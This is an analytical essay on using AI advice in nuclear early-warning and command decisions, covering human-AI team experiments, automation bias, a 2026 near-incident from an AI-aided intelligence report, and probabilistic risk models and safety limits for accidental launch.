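Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People were poor at spotting fake reviews, for example, so they presumably could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

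The evidence favours using AI advice over having people decide alone, which is the relevant comparison for nuclear advice. It also shows that an AI adviser should be judged by how much it improves people's decisions, rather than by whether it makes fewer mistakes than they do. The bird-identifying AI was eight points less accurate than people but still raised their accuracy by nine points, because it made different mistakes and people could often tell when it was right. In the hotel task, the AI was 18 points more accurate than people, but its advice raised their accuracy by only 14 points.

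These results are averages over tasks in which mistakes are fairly common, so they are weak evidence about a rare false alarm, where a single wrong decision could outweigh thousands of small improvements. The AI systems were also less capable than those of 2026. As AI gets better than people at more tasks, more decisions may resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

### When AI supplies the facts

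Participants in these experiments could usually check the advice against a picture or a list of indicators, but a commander may have nothing to check it against. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, warned that the most serious nuclear risks of AI might come from its "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. He said that the most advanced models increase automation bias and create a more insidious danger he called "epistemic capture".

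The phrase suggests a commander who understands events entirely through AI. Automation bias is a failure to check a machine's answer, but even a conscientious commander in this position might have no independent evidence to check it against. In the earlier calculation, an officer who knew only what the AI had reported would accept nearly all of its false alarms. The pair would then err in almost 1 per cent of cases, about as often as the AI alone.

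In 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had combined signals intelligence with public data. The false report behind this incident was probably the one that nearly "started a war" between the US and China that spring. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report.

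If so, a person reviewed the AI's work, and the mistake still got as far as a planned military operation. Officers further along would have been reading an intelligence report, not AI advice, so training them to be sceptical of AI would help only if they knew AI had been involved. In his 2025 article, Shanahan therefore called for officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give a commander a reason to ask for the original evidence, but Shanahan also warned that a real crisis might leave no time to ask.

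An adversary could exploit the same weakness. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a system drawing on more data is more useful but also easier to feed forged documents and images. Several analysts whose software drew on the same forgery might then reach the same false conclusion and seem to confirm one another.

### How AI could make people more cautious

If AI advice can persuade people to go to war, which is Shanahan's concern, it might also persuade them not to. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could recognise patterns faster than people and so give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. She also warns that it could raise false alarms. AI could save only a little time in a missile attack, but it might save more in a crisis lasting days if it detected early that each side was misreading the other's military exercises.

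AI could also identify a faulty sensor or point out that two displays disagree, as they did in 1979 and 1980. Sankaran's proposed adviser would go further and present the case that an alert is false. Over-reliance would then make officers more cautious, because those who tend to believe the software would also tend to believe its case against the alert.

A government could build on this by allowing software to flag alarms as possibly false but never to raise them. Officers who trusted it too much might miss an attack or respond late, which would be less dangerous for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. But officers who expect the software to flag false alarms may take the absence of a flag as confirmation that an alarm is real. Designers would need to test how people respond both with and without a flag.

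*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges concerns about accidental escalation but argues that the mostly negative literature covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. Singer, who doubts that leaders would defer to AI, notes in AI Frontiers that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

What people say about AI may be a poor guide to how they use it. The West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people, yet they changed their answers about as often when advised by an AI (6.5 per cent) as when advised by a human analyst (6.1 per cent).

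### Remedies that researchers have tested

Vaccaro and colleagues found that having the AI explain itself or state how confident it is made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can make both right and wrong answers more persuasive.

Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on results. When people got explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit. Only ten of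 the 74 papers included any feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Warning officers could get this kind of feedback on ordinary launches but not on real attacks. They would learn from simulated attacks only how reliable the AI is against attacks its designers had imagined.

Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested may also help. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was unfinished. The comparable members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

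*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and others of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work on to the other. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the AI's answer independently. If the procedure allowed time, a warning officer could do this by checking the raw satellite and radar data and recording a judgement while the AI prepares its own.

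Another approach, similar to Mineiro's suggestion, is to divide the task in advance so that AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments of this kind. On average, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the margin of error ranged from a substantial loss to a large gain.

The failure Tao staged during training had the largest effect on a nuclear decision, and it would be easy to copy. Warning crews already hold exercises, and instructors could have the software raise a false alarm in some of them and miss an attack in others. They should also include exercises in which the AI is right and everything else looks normal, to test whether crews have learned when to distrust the AI or just to distrust it in general.

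## Risk models built from parts, and proposed safety limits

No government can watch a warning system for millions of years to see how often it causes a mistaken launch. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft face the same difficulty, so they break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step from tests or records where these exist, and combine the estimates. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, could in principle show whether adding AI to nuclear warning systems makes a mistaken launch more or less likely.

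### Fault trees, event trees and human error

A fault tree starts with an accident, such as a president launching on a false alarm, and works back to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND if all of them are needed, and with OR if any one is enough. Probabilities multiply at an AND if the events are independent, and roughly add at an OR if the probabilities are small. An event tree works forward from an initial fault, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails.

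Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the Concorde crash of July 2000 to show how a risk model built from parts can work for an accident that has never happened. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft.

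The tree should also include human errors, and estimating how likely they are is called human reliability analysis. Elise Rowan reviews the field in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Early methods gave each human task a probability of failure, as if the person were a mechanical part. In one naval example, an analyst put the chance of a mistake in pressing a power button at 1 in a million because the operator was well trained, and offered no other evidence. Supporting that figure would take about 3 million error-free presses. Newer methods allow for stress, fatigue and poor training, but as of 2015 researchers had yet to validate many of them. Skipped steps are fairly easy to model because the procedure lists the steps, but wrong actions are harder because there are so many a person could take.

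Analysts ask experts when there are no records. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study for Congress, concluded that expert opinion is often all analysts have for some parts of the risk.

### Reactors since 1975 and warheads since 1968

American officials first used the method on a large scale to reassure the public about nuclear power. The MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led a three-year, $3 million project that produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its summary gave very low accident probabilities and played down how uncertain they were. Outside reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission disavowed the summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The team's list of possible failures proved more useful than its overall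 probabilities. According to the commission's historian, the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant causes of meltdown risk, and both played a part in the accident.

Confidence in the method recovered. By 1986 the commission had a numerical benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

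Nuclear warheads have had numerical safety limits for longer. In March 1968 the Pentagon official Carl Walske set the maximum chance that faulty components would cause a premature nuclear explosion. The limit is 1 in 1 billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in 1 million in an accident such as a fire. If 4,000 warheads each just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance of any of them exploding in this way over their lifetimes would be 4 in a million. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on warhead safety, lists four accidents between 1961 and 1968 that led to these limits. In the earliest, a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and only one of a bomb's four safety switches still worked.

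Not all of the weapons met these limits. A later safety panel, whose findings appear in *Nuclear weapon safety*, found that most of the stockpile would need modifying or retiring, and that some weapons lacked the data for a credible analysis. But engineers can at least test how warhead components respond to heat and shock.

Walske's limits don't cover launches. The Pentagon assesses those in two separate analyses, described in DoD's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996). One covers unauthorised launches, meaning deliberate launches before a valid order. The other covers accidental launches and "may or may not be quantitative". Rowan found no public account of the standards officials apply to the results. By these definitions, neither analysis covers a president who believes a false warning and gives a valid order, which is the mistake that bad AI advice would be most likely to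 cause.

### Judging nuclear command by its results

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose filling this gap with an approach from reactor regulation. The NRC illustrates that approach with a skydiving example, in which a regulator can require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without saying whether a ripcord or an automatic device should open it. A promise to keep a human in the loop is like requiring the ripcord, because it specifies a method but not the result it must achieve.

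Saltini and Pan propose that the United States and China first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. They would then turn this goal into measurable objectives, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. The same limit would apply whether a system runs on floppy disks or the latest AI.

They offer the number as an example and do not derive it. It also covers only false alarms, so a government would need a second limit for misses.

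Saltini and Pan doubt that the plan will work as intended, because countries may find that they cannot confidently quantify the risk, or that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control guarantees little. That is plausible if governments are candid about the uncertainty, but the history of the reactor study suggests that they may instead publish a reassuring number.

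### An event tree for one false threat

As an illustration, Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that begins when an AI system invents a threat. They give no probabilities, but it is easy to try some:

| Step | Assumed rate |
|---|---|
| The AI reports a false threat | Once a year |
| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 in 1,000 |
| The operator checks the source data and misses the error | 1 in 100 |
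| The leader acts on the false threat | 1 in 100 |

*1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001*

The result is 1 mistaken launch in 10 million years, which equals the proposed limit. A government could support these figures with about 3,000 failure-free tests of the redundant systems and 300 each of operators and leaders. Testing the whole system directly would take about 30 million years.

The shortcut depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the same AI feed misleads both people, the leader might err half the time once the operator has erred:

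*1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000005*

That is a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, fifty times the limit, even though each person might still fail only 1 test in 100 on their own. If the redundant systems also used a similar model and repeated a tenth of its false threats, the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000 a year.

Discovering this through ordinary testing would be slow, because the operator errs in 1 case in 100. Testers would need about 30,000 cases to see 300 in which the leader had a chance to catch the operator's mistake. It would be much faster to have an actor play an operator who wrongly confirms the threat, and then count how many leaders object.

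In November 1979 officers outside NORAD had an independent check, because some sensor data reached them directly. Software that merged all the data before anyone saw it would remove that check, even if it was more accurate on average.

### Published estimates of accidental war

The most detailed public model of this kind covers decisions made by people without AI. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false warning. An ordinary false alarm can reach the leader if officers keep raising it to higher levels. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can also reach the leader if nobody explains it in time. A terrorist nuclear explosion could also be mistaken for an attack by the other country, but it contributes much less of the risk in the model.

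Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range, and a computer drew values from those ranges 10,000 times. Their preprint gives these chances of a mistaken launch per year:

| Assumption about leaders | Median | Mean | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

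The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Even the lowest figure, 0.001 per cent, is 100 times Saltini and Pan's limit. If the model is roughly right, present arrangements already far exceed that limit, so exceeding it would not by itself show that an AI system was worse than what exists.

History is only a weak check on these models. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the warning systems had worked in much the same way since 1975. On that assumption, the 37 years without a mistaken launch up to 2012 rule out an average risk above about 8 per cent a year, but they don't rule out a lower one.

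Hellman puts the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, from all causes, at around 1 per cent a year, which would mean a 57 per cent chance over an 85-year lifetime. He starts with one figure that is clearly too high (1 per cent a day) and one that is clearly too low (1 in a million a year), then moves each toward the other in steps of a factor of ten until he can no longer easily rule it out. The National Academies thought this approach deserved more study but noted that few people had tested it. Hellman's figure is close to the first median in the table, but the two are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

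Barrett's 2016 report for RAND used simpler fault trees to describe three routes to an inadvertent war, and observed that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) broadened the subject from false alarms to nuclear war in general. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found many official analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk.

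### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, and the preprint list where the numbers came from:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences over possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | Counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | Counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
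| US-Russian crises | 0 to 6 per century, most likely 2 | Judgement, based mainly on Cuba in 1962 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The figures for leaders come from a standard Bayesian formula. If nobody launched in any of *n* past cases, and every launch probability seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2). One case gives a third, and no cases give a half. The 50 per cent average for a crisis therefore reflects a lack of past cases and is not evidence that leaders are inclined to launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they left out many ways for things to go wrong, so the total could be too low.

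Even the counts are doubtful. They show at most two threat assessment conferences in any year, but in June 1978 William Odom recorded that year's third. The counts were also 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them. Their model also assumes that Russian warning systems behave like American ones.

Officials with access to secret data could improve the estimates for equipment. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines Strategic Command's testing rules, notes that performance figures for NC3 are classified and that the rules contain no measure of AI reliability. But there are no secret records of how presidents respond to convincing false alarms in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues had to guess the number for that response completely, and it is probably the number an AI adviser would affect most.

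### Whether a poor model can still rank two designs

A government choosing between two designs may only need to know which one is less risky. The National Academies concluded that such relative results may be more useful to decision-makers than estimates of absolute risk. They also pointed out that analysts generally need an absolute figure to calculate a relative one.

Sometimes the absolute figure cancels out. In the event tree, giving the leader a separate source of sensor data could cut the risk by a factor of fifty, whether the AI invents one threat a year or a hundred. Barrett and colleagues also got a stable ranking when they compared two reforms:

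| Change by both countries | Median risk if leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Median risk if only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Forces off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Missile submarines kept far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines ranks first in both columns, although the risks themselves differ by up to a factor of ten. The ranking depends on what the model includes, and the figures leave out a danger that Barrett and colleagues note. A country could exploit the other's trust by bringing its submarines close for a surprise attack.

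Rankings become unreliable when a design makes one route to disaster less likely and another more likely. For example, an AI system might reduce the risk in peacetime by 60 per cent but raise it in crises by 50 per cent, because it handles unfamiliar situations badly. In the first version of the model, about half the risk comes from peacetime and half from crises, so the total would fall by about 5 per cent. In the second version, all the risk comes from crises, so the total would rise by 50 per cent. Two analysts who agree about the AI's effects could therefore disagree about whether to use it if they disagree about how much of the risk comes from crises.

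Even then, researchers can use the model to work out what they need to measure. An AI system that produces fewer false threats could still raise the risk if it made people more likely to act on the rest. In Tao's experiment, the AI with a good record made people about three and a half times as likely to launch. If leaders reacted in the same way, the AI would have to eliminate about 72 per cent of false threats just to keep the risk from rising. A larger experiment could make that figure more precise.

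### Effects outside the single decision

An error rate per decision takes for granted how long people have to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the share of alarms still unexplained after *t* minutes is:

*e^(−t ÷ m)*

Here *m* is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. If it is 3.5 minutes, the middle of Barrett and colleagues' range, about 14 per cent of alarms remain unexplained after seven minutes and 37 per cent after three and a half. If faster weapons or AI-assisted attacks halved the time available, software would have to halve *m* too to keep the risk the same. Barrett and colleagues had little data to support this formula, but it explains why moving submarines helps so much in their model. They thought that in a crisis the United States would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide after signs of a land-based missile attack, but only about three after signs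 of a submarine attack.

Rivals may also react to American AI in ways that raise the risk. In the model, Russia is as likely as the United States to receive a false warning, so each country accounts for half the risk. If AI halved the American share, but Russia rushed its own AI into service in response and raised its share by 50 per cent, the total would not change. Saltini and Pan think that countries at a disadvantage may accept more risk in exchange for faster decisions. Nobody has measured this effect, and the model leaves it out because it treats crises as unaffected by countries' choices. According to the National Academies, American intelligence assessments do not cover how adversaries interact with US plans, so they would not necessarily fill the gap.

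Better sensors and software may also give people more alarms to assess. The National Academies describe how managers at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores highly enriched uranium, combined a new alarm system with the old one to save money and ended up with about ten times as many false alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences and hammered on the storage building before a guard confronted them. In the event tree, ten times as many false threats would raise the risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. If the extra alarms also made operators careless, so that they missed 1 error in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the risk would reach 1 in 200,000.

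These effects can also favour AI. Software that filtered out harmless signals would leave officers with fewer alarms and more time to assess each one. An accuracy test on a fixed set of cases would not measure that benefit either.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for dangerous weaknesses without calculating their probability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Isabelle Williams of the Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately.

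Reviewers of AI decision support could trace a warning from the sensors to the president and mark every point where software selects, merges or summarises the data. They could then check whether the operator, the backup system and the president all rely on the same model, and whether anyone can still see the original readings. If these checks reveal a problem, the government can add a separate data line even if it doesn't know whether the present risk is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 2,000.

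Independent review matters because the organisations that build and operate American nuclear weapons also assess their safety each year. As Rowan points out, assessors may have an interest in finding their own system safe. But independent reviewers would need access to highly secret systems, and the public might never learn what they found.

Reviewers can also overlook things. According to the National Academies, a reliable risk analysis needs a list of the ways to reach disaster that is, in principle, complete. A review needs one too. A review also cannot show that AI makes fewer mistakes than the officers it advises. It works best with an event tree, which shows which safeguards have to be independent. Reviewers can then check whether they are. If two safeguards share a source, testers can feed both the same false threat and count how often both fail.
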